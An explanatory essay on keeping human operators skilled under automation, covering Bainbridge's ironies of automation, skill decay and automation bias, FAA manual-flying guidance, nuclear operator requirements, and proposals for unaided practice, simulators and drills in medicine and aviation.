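# Human-only periods and rotation through complex cases: keeping operators skilled under automation

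## Why automation leaves operators out of practice

When a machine does most of a job, a person usually watches it and steps in if it fails. Pilots do this with an autopilot, control-room staff with the system that holds a reactor at its set temperature, and doctors with software that marks suspicious tissue on a screen. Anyone who runs, supervises or checks an automated process is an operator. An operator's unaided skill is how well they do the task with the automation switched off. Since the automation is nearly always on, they seldom use that skill. Some organisations try to maintain this skill by turning the machine off for part of the working day, sharing hard cases among staff, or rehearsing emergencies. People have debated whether this is worthwhile since at least the early 1980s.

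### A night in a control room

Suppose an operator has spent ten years controlling a chemical reactor by hand. When the plant needs a higher temperature, he makes two or three adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly to the new level and stays there. Then the company installs an automatic controller that does this slightly better, and for the next eight years he watches a screen instead of making the adjustments himself.

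One night an alarm sounds. The temperature is drifting and the controller cannot hold it, so he switches to manual. His first correction is slightly too large and too late, and the temperature overshoots. He corrects the other way and it drops too far. He cannot tell whether the reactor is swinging because something is broken or because of his own corrections, a problem he never had in his old job. He also does not know what the process was doing over the previous half-hour, because he was not required to follow it.

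In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation could leave an experienced operator out of practice. The five-page paper is mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck, and is still the usual starting point for the subject.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates everything he can specify and leaves the operator the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice, the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to work out what has gone wrong.

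In Bainbridge's account, manual skill suffers first. Physical skills deteriorate without use, she wrote, particularly the finer control of gain (how big a correction to make) and timing. Studies of process operators had compared experienced and inexperienced people making a step change, or moving the process from one level to another. The experienced operators took the fewest actions and brought the output quickly to its target, while the inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. A practised operator can predict roughly what an action will do. Someone out of practice has to act, then wait to see the result, which takes time. The result is also hard to interpret, and each botched correction creates more work.

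The studies she relied on, however, compared novices with experts, not lapsed experts with practised ones, so she was inferring that a lapsed expert comes to resemble a novice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises later research that complicates this inference. The research found that unused skills decay faster for cognitive and accuracy-based tasks than for physical ones, and that pilots who rely on cockpit automation retain their control skills better than the thinking that manual flight requires. If control rooms follow the same pattern, a reactor operator's loss of diagnostic skill is a greater risk than the loss of manual skill.

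Bainbridge argued separately that operators lose knowledge because people retrieve things from long-term memory efficiently only if they use them often. Her example was a subject that someone once passed an exam in and then ignored. Operators also learn how a plant behaves only by using their knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom theory is not enough without practical exercises, because learners have no framework for it. Operators need this knowledge when an unfamiliar fault occurs, because they can work out a new strategy only from a good understanding of the process.

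Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up predictions and partly formed decisions as well as learning the readings. An operator who has only been monitoring and must act immediately has to do without most of this preparation.

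These problems matter more because when an operator has to take over from the automation, something is probably wrong with the process and ordinary actions may not work. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but disuse has made them less skilled and their own corrections are adding to their workload.

Calling a supervisor, watching more closely or keeping a log that managers require does not help an out-of-practice operator much. The supervisor is out of practice too. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People can also write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

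In a plant with frequent alarms, operators get plenty of experience controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work, but they get none in a plant where they almost never have to intervene. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

An organisation's incentives can easily work against keeping staff in practice. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated checker both look for errors. As the checker improves, each extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so there is less reason to maintain that skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors in normal running, does no routine practice, and detects 21.5 percent when the checker first fails.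 With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These numbers come from assumptions, not from a real workplace, and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once. The illustration still shows how a sensible manager who isn't complacent could run down the skill reserve, which is the unaided skill an organisation holds for when the automation fails.

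### Her remedy, and its limits

In one sentence, Bainbridge suggested that operators might have hands-on control for a short period in each shift. She added that if this suggestion was "laughable", they must have simulator practice. She did not say how long the period should be and reported no trial of it.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators had, in effect, created their own human-only periods. Managers had to be present during the night shift, or the staff would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it. The job is tolerable for an operator who knows he can take over, but without that confidence it is very boring and still carries great responsibility.

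She also thought that some situations should not depend on a skilled human. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wrote, the plant should shut down automatically. Some failures, such as those in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, develop within seconds and without warning, so they need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Operators need practice for the cases in between, where the process cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and a person has enough time to help.

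### Four problems that look alike

The man at the reactor may have several things wrong with him, and practice would not cure them all.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of use. It is usually called deskilling when the cause is handing the work to a machine. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats deskilling as the failure with the most straightforward remedy in principle, which is to bring back the practice that the machine displaced. It is also the easiest failure to see, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do. Unaided practice is the natural remedy if the skill has really faded, as it may have among the colonoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell after AI arrived in their clinics, in a study that Gan and Gan discuss.

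Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the machine did the work during training. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, list it among the risks of letting learners hand clinical reasoning to AI. Bainbridge had earlier reported a concern that automated process plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Someone who never learned a skill cannot refresh it with an hour of manual work per shift, and needs teaching and feedback over many cases, much of it with the machine off.

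A senior doctor can be rusty at one thing and a beginner at another, so seniority is a poor guide to which problem a person has. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still have a weak or missing "illness script", a mental outline of how a disease presents, for a particular condition.

Situation awareness is knowing the current state of the process and where it is heading. Even a fully practised operator can lose it after an hour of attending to something else, and last month's practice will not restore it, because the operator needs to know what the reactor is doing tonight. A manual spell during the same shift might help, because operators have to follow a process to control it. The closest evidence is about attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated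 systems*, had people work through three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, steering and managing fuel while an automated system handled engine status. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some participants then ran the engine task themselves for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation came back on, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never run the task themselves. The result was the same whether the experimenters gave the ten minutes to everyone in a group or only to those who had been monitoring badly. Because the benefit appeared within the same experiment, it is evidence that a manual spell makes people more alert soon afterwards, not that it preserves skill over months.

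Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's bad advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem it fails to flag (an omission error). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not prevent them. A more recent trial fits that conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The group given sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

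Those doctors did worse because of what was on the screen, not because they had forgotten their medicine in 75 minutes. A weekly session without the screen probably wouldn't change that, except by making them surer of their own judgement. Changing the aid looks more direct. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors faced a similar test, and those who also saw accuracy ratings and a traffic-light signal beside the AI's answers scored 7.6 points higher. The signal came from three other language models, so doctors who rely on it shift some of their trust from one machine to several. Experiencing the aid's failures helps only partly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, trainees who had experienced an alarm system missing faults later made fewer omission errors but just as many commission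 errors. Bainbridge had already warned that artificially raising the failure rate would lose the operator's trust.

A score taken with the automation on cannot show whether an operator's problem is poor awareness, deference to the machine or lack of skill. Gan and Gan make this point about competence in particular. A better check is to give the operator time to read the state of the process, then switch the automation off. If the operator copes, the problem was awareness or deference. If not, past records should show whether the skill has faded or was never there.

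### The forms that practice takes

A human-only period is a case, shift or day of real work that people deliberately do without the automation. Bainbridge's manual spell is one example. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly suggests that workplaces using AI agents deliberately give people some of the tasks so that they keep their skills.

Rotation is a schedule that gives each operator a turn at specified roles or kinds of case, with the automation on or off. It is mainly used for complex cases, which need diagnosis or judgement beyond the routine procedure and might otherwise always go to the same two or three experts.

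In a drill, operators rehearse a specified event, in a simulator or on site, with no real outcome at stake. Trainers can also plant a seeded case, one with a known answer, among other cases to test or train detection. Some regulators set a practice floor, the minimum recent practice an operator needs to keep working. American airline pilots, for instance, need three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Operators can meet some practice floors without any unaided work, since the American rule for reactor operators counts shifts spent performing the job rather than hours with the automation off.

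### Where opinion divides

People who accept Bainbridge's diagnosis disagree about the remedy. Some want operators to practise on the job, through human-only periods, because real work brings context and surprises. Others want them to practise off the job, for example in a simulator, which can safely reproduce a fault that occurs in a plant only once in twenty years. But trainers can rehearse only what they have thought of. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no new training. The pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down, so they could hardly have practised responding to it.

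The remaining position is to reduce unaided practice and work instead on better automation, safer shutdown or better-designed aids. A physician argues in the newsletter samirgrovermd that, in some areas of medicine, insisting on manual performance is inefficient when a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists. On this view, a profession should decide which skills to give up and which to maintain at a safe baseline.

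Much of the disagreement is about facts. If unaided skill fades slowly, or an hour a month is enough to maintain it, practice takes little time and the case for dropping it is weak. If operators need to practice a day a week, that case is much stronger. The choice between real work and simulators depends heavily on how well skills practiced in a simulator carry over to real work. Other relevant facts are how often and how quickly the automation fails, and whether the process can safely stop while someone thinks.

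Even with good answers to all of these questions, people would still disagree about the practice. Where the machine performs better than the person, a patient whose appointment falls in a human-only period gets somewhat worse care so that another patient will be safer when the machine breaks down.

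## The case for switching automation off during real work

People who favour human-only periods accept that some cases will go slightly worse without automation, because they think real work is the best training an operator can get and the hardest for an employer to cancel.

### What real work provides

An operator who runs a reactor by hand for an hour each shift has to deal with whatever happens during that hour. A valve may be sticking, the feed may be colder than usual, or a colleague may ring with a question halfway through a correction. No trainer has to plan these complications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says something similar about pilots in *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance for airlines: the variability of ordinary flights should let them keep gaining experience and refining their skills.

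Real work gives operators varied practice, but a fault that occurs once in twenty years will almost certainly not occur during a period of manual control. Working manually mainly maintains the skills that every emergency requires, such as steadying the process and knowing what normal looks like. In Bainbridge's account, operators use this kind of knowledge to work out how to handle an unfamiliar fault. Ordinary practice should therefore help with rare events even though it does not rehearse them.

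Real work also has consequences. Sunjoo Advani, whose firm surveyed airlines about manual flying in 2025, calls simulators "fantastic tools" but also "very forgiving". According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an account of his talk at a training conference, real flights add actual weather, busier traffic, fatigue and surprise. Advani also argued that real flights build confidence, which is hard to do in a simulator. This is an experienced trainer's judgement, and Halldale describes no comparison between pilots who practised on real flights and those who practised in simulators.

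The feedback argument is strong in a cockpit or control room, where a clumsy correction shows up within seconds or minutes, but much weaker in medicine. A doctor who misses a small tumour on a scan may hear about it two years later, or never. Switching the AI off gives the doctor practice at reading scans but doesn't show them what they overlooked. The clinic would have to provide that feedback, perhaps by running the AI on the same images afterwards and reviewing the differences.

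The last argument is that practice during real work is harder to cut than simulator training. A manager can halve the budget for simulator courses next year without anything visibly going wrong, and in Gan and Gan's model even a sensible manager has reason to do so. Manual flying during real flights needs no separate budget, because the aircraft has to descend anyway and the airline is already paying both pilots. If it is a routine part of how the airline flies, nobody has to defend it each year when the budget is set.

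That argument assumes the practice really is part of the job. American aviation is a useful test of that assumption, because the regulator has been asking airlines since at least 2013 to have pilots fly manually during real flights.

### What the FAA asks of airlines

In January 2013 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after a recent analysis of data from normal flights, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA did not say how large the increase was. It reasoned that continuous use of the autopilot and automatic throttle does not reinforce manual skills and could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when the aircraft gets into a bad state. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when suitable, for example when workload was low, and to keep the automation for busy periods and procedures that need its precision.

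In a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA went further and asked airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival, at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. The 2022 circular, AC 120-123, repeats this advice and sets out what an airline's policy should contain.

An airline that follows the FAA circular identifies when manual flying is suitable, including in which phases of flight. It also tells crews what to consider before they disconnect the autopilot. The FAA's list includes weather and terrain, time of day, traffic, the state of the aircraft, the crew's experience, physical or psychological strain, and difficulties with air traffic control or the procedure. The captain then decides case by case. On a clear morning with little traffic, a captain might let the first officer disconnect the autopilot at the start of the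 descent and fly manually to the runway. With thunderstorms near the airport and a first officer in their second week on the aircraft, the same captain would probably leave it on.

The FAA also advises airlines to let pilots practise with different combinations of equipment switched off, because "manual" covers a wide range. Under its definition, a pilot is flying manually whenever they physically control the aircraft's attitude or thrust, even if other automation is still running. For example, the flight director may still be calculating the path and showing the pilot where to steer. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but follows the flight director practises handling the controls, but gets less practice at working out the path from speed, height and position. Research suggests that pilots retain their handling skills better than the thinking skills behind them, so an airline that counted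 only autopilot-off time might not give pilots enough practice at the skills they are more likely to lose.

The FAA states in the circular that its advice does not have the force of law. The binding requirements apply to training, where airline pilots must fly a set list of manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, recovery from a stall, flying with unreliable airspeed readings, and a take-off with a simulated engine failure. On ordinary flights, the FAA encourages manual flying but lets the airline and the captain decide how much to do.

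It also advises against two kinds of policy. One is a blanket rule, such as never hand-flying at night, because it takes the decision away from the captain. The other is a quota. Since 2017 the FAA has advised airlines not to require a fixed amount of manual flying, such as at least ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for it. The FAA does not spell out the danger, but a quota could give a pilot who is two hours short at the end of the month a reason to disconnect the autopilot in weather that would normally make them leave it on.

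### How much pilots fly by hand

Three years after the first alert, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General tried to find out whether it had worked. For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the office examined the FAA's oversight and visited nine airlines picked at random from 81. It found that the FAA had no way to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. The FAA had not checked whether airlines had increased manual flying since the alert.

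Most of the airlines did not know either. Only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot in daily operations. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, which is a problem for the view that real work is the safest place to keep in practice. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. This resembles the FAA's own advice, but the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

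So manual flying can disappear without anyone cutting a budget. An airline can end it by changing its written procedures, and captains can end it by deciding against it on each flight. A cancelled simulator course leaves a gap in the training records, but skipped manual flying may not, so the budget argument for practising during real work holds only where somebody counts the practice.

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to a 2013 training rule that added several manual manoeuvres. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the additions were enough. In October 2020, the FAA sought comments on a plan to survey airlines about their response to the 2017 alert, saying it had identified no other source for the information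 it still needed.

Asking pilots how often they hand-fly is a poor substitute for counting how often they do it. The Inspector General described a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced American airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on manual manoeuvres still fell below the FAA's standard when they had only basic instruments. The auditors concluded that pilots may overestimate their skill. Another possibility is that the pilots did hand-fly often, but with the flight director on, and so had little practice at what the test required. Either way, pilots saying they hand-fly regularly is weak evidence that they could cope with a serious failure.

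### Why pilots leave the autopilot on

Airspace rules and airport procedures also limit manual flying. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may fly 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000, and airlines require the autopilot to keep that separation. This rules out manual practice for much of a jet's cruise. Busy airports increasingly use arrival routes that depend on satellite navigation and automated flight. The Inspector General found that seven of the ten busiest American airports significantly increased the number of these routes between 2010 and 2013, and expected opportunities for manual flying to keep shrinking. Airlines that rely on real flights for practice therefore do not control how much practice is available.

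Pilots may also worry about being seen to fly less precisely than the autopilot. Many airlines run flight-data monitoring, in which staff check recordings from each flight for breaches of set limits, such as an approach that is too fast or too steep. A rusty pilot is more likely than the autopilot to breach one. In the survey by Advani's firm, one comment was that fear of showing up in this monitoring is "quite high" and limits manual flying.

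The comment is plausible but second-hand, because the respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots describing what they believed about other pilots. The survey covered 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers), and Halldale gives no figure for how many respondents mentioned the fear. If they are right, the recordings that could show how much pilots fly by hand also discourage them from doing it. An airline could reduce this problem by using the data to count manual flying and promising not to penalise small deviations during it. Advani suggested bringing safety departments, which see the deviations, closer to training departments, which might be able to explain them.

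Less experienced pilots tend to hand-fly less than experienced ones, so a voluntary system can give the most practice to those who need it least. A captain who feels rusty also has a reason to leave the autopilot on. The same thing could happen in a control room or a clinic if staff could choose whether to take unaided cases. Rotation would prevent this by giving each person a turn. Similarly, on long flights that carry extra pilots, some may spend little time at the controls, so the FAA advises airlines to give them regular hands-on experience in a control seat.

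Most of the managers favoured manual practice during ordinary flights, and many wanted more of it, but they disagreed about whether any should be mandatory. Thirty percent admitted to limited knowledge of how well their own pilots fly manually. All the European respondents said they knew, although Advani questioned some of those answers because the knowledge came from safety departments and not from training staff. At one airline outside Europe, a separate analysis of flight data found that 25 to 30 percent of pilots applied a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This suggests that some of them needed practice they weren't getting, but it cannot show that their skill had declined without earlier data from the same pilots.

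AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which 36 percent of pilots said that their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. This low figure may understate airlines' support for manual flying. A pilot at an airline that followed the FAA's advice exactly would have to consider weather, traffic and fatigue before disconnecting the autopilot, and could reasonably call those restrictions.

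The largest American pilots' union wants more hand-flying. Wendy Morse, a Boeing 787 captain and first vice president of the Air Line Pilots Association, said that pilots should "go back to our roots" and keep up their manual skills throughout their careers, as Ewing reports in *Union Urges 'Back-to-Basics' Approach to Pilot Skills*. In FLYING's summary of the same interview, Morse recommends regular hand-flying, even up to cruise altitude, which is close to what the FAA has advised since 2017. The union also campaigns against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing what human pilots contribute. But Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, also found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. The group blamed a lack of training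 and guidance.

### Rules that count activity

Regulators set some binding minimums for practice. *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, requires airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, but allows all of them to be done in an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, in the aircraft or a simulator. These must include a take-off with the most critical engine failing, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest height the airline is authorised to use, and a landing to a full stop.

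The rule does not mention the autopilot. Pilots still do a little manual flying, because the FAA generally bars airline crews from using the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless it has approved a lower height. But on a suitably equipped aircraft, the automation can control almost everything from shortly after take-off until landing. A pilot could meet the rule's minimum four times a year and hand-fly for only a few minutes each time.

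The equivalent rule for commuter and charter flights, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, requires a captain carrying passengers to have made three take-offs and three landings as "the sole manipulator of the flight controls". That wording comes closer to requiring hands-on flying, although it most obviously excludes help from another pilot. It at least shows that a regulator can define minimum practice by what the person does, not just by what the aircraft does.

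Nuclear operators have a higher minimum. To keep an active licence at an American power reactor, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, according to eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a week and a half of full-time work. An operator who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before returning, including a full tour of the plant and all required shift handovers.

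These requirements are well suited to operators who have been away and need to learn what has changed in the plant, who is working on it and how the crew passes information along. Supervised shifts with handovers teach this. The requirements are less suited to addressing the loss of skills for tasks the automation now performs, because an operator can meet them by supervising the control system while it holds the reactor steady for all seven shifts.

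Shifts are easy to count because the plant already records who worked when. Unaided practice is harder to record. Somebody has to decide which functions must be off and for how long, and then distinguish an hour of real manual control from an hour in which nothing needed adjusting. Regulators may have settled for attendance partly because it is easy to check, although their reasons are not stated in the rules.

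The United States is relaxing the requirement for specially licensed operators at some new reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary of new federal rules, describes a general licence for operators at certain plants, particularly those that do not depend on people for core safety functions. Bainbridge would probably have approved of the principle, since she thought some failures need a reliable automatic response. If a plant can reach a safe state without its operators, the case for switching off its automation to keep them in practice is much weaker.

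### Proposals in medicine

Doctors have begun to propose minimums that, unlike those in aviation and nuclear power, would count work done without automation. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) suggest that as AI becomes routine, hospitals consider "manual proficiency quotas", under which each practising clinician would handle a minimum number of cases without it. Most of the group are eye doctors and researchers, but it also includes staff from Lufthansa's flight safety department. They do not say how many cases the quotas should require, and they have not tested the idea.

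In their scheme, the unaided cases would also help monitor performance. Hospitals test AI systems carefully but rarely test experienced doctors once they have passed their specialist exams. Ong and colleagues cite Britain's diabetic eye screening programme as an exception because it regularly checks how accurately its human graders read images. Results from no-AI cases would give other services a baseline, and a later change could reveal that the doctor's or the AI's performance had drifted. The group also proposes unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI to see whether staff can work safely without it.

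Measuring a doctor's unaided skill may require far more cases than maintaining it. A doctor who finds adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in a quarter of colonoscopies would expect to find them in five of twenty unaided procedures, but could easily find them in three or seven by chance. Ong and colleagues cite a study in which detection fell by six percentage points among doctors who had been using AI, a drop of about one patient in twenty. A quota of twenty cases a year might therefore keep the doctor in practice but would provide very little evidence of whether they were getting worse. A hospital could pool a department's results to detect a general decline, but this would not show which doctors needed help.

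A quota also suits medicine better than flying in one respect. A captain cannot know at the start of a month what the weather will be on its last day, while a clinic can schedule unaided sessions, choose low-risk patients and have a colleague available. A quota is therefore less likely to push doctors into practising at a bad moment. However, aircraft already record what their pilots do, while many hospitals would have to build a system to record which cases a doctor handled without AI.

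Ong and colleagues would go further for doctors still in training, perhaps restricting their access to AI in patient care until they have basic clinical competence. The case for real unaided work is strongest for trainees, because they have no old skill to fall back on. They need enough no-AI cases to learn what the disease looks like, whereas an experienced doctor who does a few a month is maintaining an existing skill.

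Specialists seem receptive to such ideas. In May 2026, Marchi and Corbetta surveyed 118 lung specialists in ten countries who carry out procedures such as passing a camera into the airways (*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 2026). Eighty-four percent agreed that their field needs structured training sessions without AI, and 70 percent supported formal governance frameworks that include a minimum number of procedures without AI.

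These figures record opinions about a risk that most respondents had not yet faced, since AI was still uncommon in their field. Marchi and Corbetta invited 150 people through professional networks and did not measure anyone's skill. The 70 percent figure is also hard to interpret because the question combined governance in general with minimum volumes, and some respondents may have wanted only the former. The answers also do not favour real work over practice elsewhere. A training session without AI need not involve a patient, and slightly more respondents, 86 percent, considered simulation important for maintaining competence.

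The FAA requires pilots to perform manual manoeuvres in training and to have made recent take-offs and landings, but it only encourages manual flying on ordinary flights, and it advises airlines against hourly quotas that lack validated evidence. Marchi and Corbetta, arguing for minimum volumes, are therefore wrong to write that the FAA "mandates minimum manual flying hours" to counter the loss of skill. Their reference list contains no FAA document. Ong and colleagues correctly write that pilots are "actively encouraged" to keep up their manual skills on routine flights.

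The mistake matters because it makes an untested proposal look as if it were borrowed from aviation. Marchi and Corbetta say they intend the comparison with aviation only as an illustration, and that their specialty has no agreed minimum volumes or standard measures of competence. But a reader who takes the claim at face value would assume that the FAA had worked out how many hours a pilot needs, and that doctors could follow the same method. Research has linked recent flying practice to better manual skill, as Gan and Gan note, but the FAA has not used that link to set a number of hours. A medical society that set a minimum number of unaided procedures would be going further than the FAA has, and would have to find its own evidence for the number.

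## The case for practising in simulators and drills

People who favour simulators and drills argue that operators most need their unaided skill when something has gone badly wrong, and that an hour of manual work on an ordinary day will almost never include such an event. American airline pilots, for example, have to practise taking off with a failed engine, and no airline would shut down an engine for practice with passengers on board.

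### What rehearsal provides

If the operator at the reactor mishandles a temperature change during his hour of manual control, he has to correct it quickly because the plant is in production, and the same change may not come up again for a month. In a simulator, an instructor can stop the exercise, show him that his correction came ten seconds late, reset the process and let him try it six more times that morning. The operator can also make serious mistakes without damaging the plant, and so find out what happens when he waits too long.

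Jeffrey Barsuk, who led a group of medical educators at Northwestern University, makes the same argument about junior doctors. In *Training Designed at Feinberg Rolled Out at VA Medical Centers* (Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine, 2014), he says that doctors who learn on real patients "cannot focus on purely learning" and get too few chances to practise. The patient's needs come first, so a supervisor may have to take over just when the trainee has most to learn.

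### Simulator sessions for pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots train in simulators throughout their careers. The European Union requires 48 hours of this training every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The sessions include whole simulated flights, in which pilots practise situation awareness as well as aircraft handling.

The American rules for reactor operators, in eCFR, are more specific about what people must practise. Operators go through consecutive training programmes of up to two years each. The standard programme lists 27 events and manoeuvres, minus any that do not apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-ups, shutdowns, leaks of reactor coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15, such as a broken steam line or control rods that will not move, every two years. They can use a simulator for anything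 they do not do on the plant itself. If the regulator approves, a plant may instead use a programme based on its own analysis of the job.

Several items on the list deal directly with automation. Operators must control the water supply to the steam generators by hand during start-up and shutdown, change the reactor's power by at least 10 percent with the control rods in manual, and respond when an automatic control system malfunctions. These exercises partly make up for the weakness of the shift requirement, which an operator can meet by watching the automation work. They do less to maintain senior operators' manual skills, because senior operators get credit for directing a manoeuvre while someone else carries it out.

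The annual operating test mainly measures what operators can do, whereas the programme trains them. The test combines a walk through the plant with a simulator session, and samples tasks such as reading instruments, responding to alarms, controlling the plant in an emergency and working as part of the crew. Taking it once a year gives operators little practice, but the results guide later training. Plants must use them to decide what each operator needs to work on, and must offer an accelerated programme to anyone who clearly needs one.

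The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets these rules, was once more cautious about simulators. Industry and the public had raised problems and uncertainties with the technology, and few simulators copied a specific plant, according to a history in the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official journal. In 1987 the Commission required licence applicants to make five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away) on the actual plant. The current rules let applicants do this in a simulator, but only one that closely matches their plant and models its most recent load of fuel. The plant's owner must keep testing the simulator and correct any differences. Simulators of this kind are expensive to build and maintain, and the Commission's acceptance of them is little evidence about cheaper ones.

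### Rehearsing an outage on site

Drills for a system outage take place where the outage would happen. In *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling*, Khozam (2026), who manages pharmacy information at two hospital trusts, recommends such drills for Britain's National Health Service. As hospitals phase out paper prescribing, new staff learn to prescribe only on a screen and have no manual skill to fall back on when the system goes down. Khozam wants hospitals to keep printed copies of the manual steps where staff will need them, and to have staff drill the steps "like a fire alarm".

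In such a drill, a ward might pretend that its prescribing system has failed. Staff would have to find the paper charts, copy each patient's medicines from whatever backup exists and get the charts to the pharmacy. They might discover that the charts are in a locked cupboard, or that nobody on the shift knows where the backup is. A simulator in another building would not reveal either problem. The drill trains staff to switch to paper and also tests the hospital's arrangements.

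A drill gives doctors much less practice in judgement than in procedure. A doctor who finds the paper chart within two minutes may still write a dangerous dose that the software would have caught. Khozam proposes drills for staff who never learned to prescribe on paper, but an occasional drill cannot teach them how. They would need ordinary teaching first, with the drill as a reminder. Khozam's article is an opinion piece and reports no trial.

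When a nuclear plant rehearses an emergency at its real control panel, the rules require operators to discuss what they would do and forbid them to move the controls. This kind of discussion is safe and cheap, and it should help operators remember the procedure and where the switches are, but it cannot improve their timing.

Ong and colleagues describe how surgeons also use drills to prepare for vitreous loss, an uncommon but potentially serious complication in which the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation. Hospitals tend to organise these drills ad hoc. Ong and colleagues also want medicine to simulate cases in which the AI fails, so that clinicians can practise deciding when to trust, question or override it, and discuss their decisions afterwards. These simulations are meant to counter automation bias as much as lost skill, but they may do little to help people reject bad advice,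 if the trainees with the unreliable alarm system are a guide.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airport baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software that the FAA was then introducing as a partial remedy. The software adds fictional weapons to the images of real bags at random and records how the screener responds. Many airports now use it.

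Threat image projection software typically adds a fictional prohibited item to the images of between 1 and 4 percent of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. The planted images can train screeners by giving them more threats to find and quick feedback, and can also test them, because the results count towards their scores. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

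It is harder to show that the planted images improve skill. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The average detection rate rose during that time. Experience, training or better recruitment might explain the rise, but screeners might also have learned to recognise the images, since each of the two libraries held only about 1,000 and the airport replaced as few as a tenth of them each year. Screeners who scored well were also better at catching testers who tried to smuggle in real items. This suggests that the planted images test the right skill, but those screeners may have been better to begin with. Rapiscan Systems, which makes such equipment, states in *Threat Image Projection* that the technique is not meant to be the only way to train people to detect threats.

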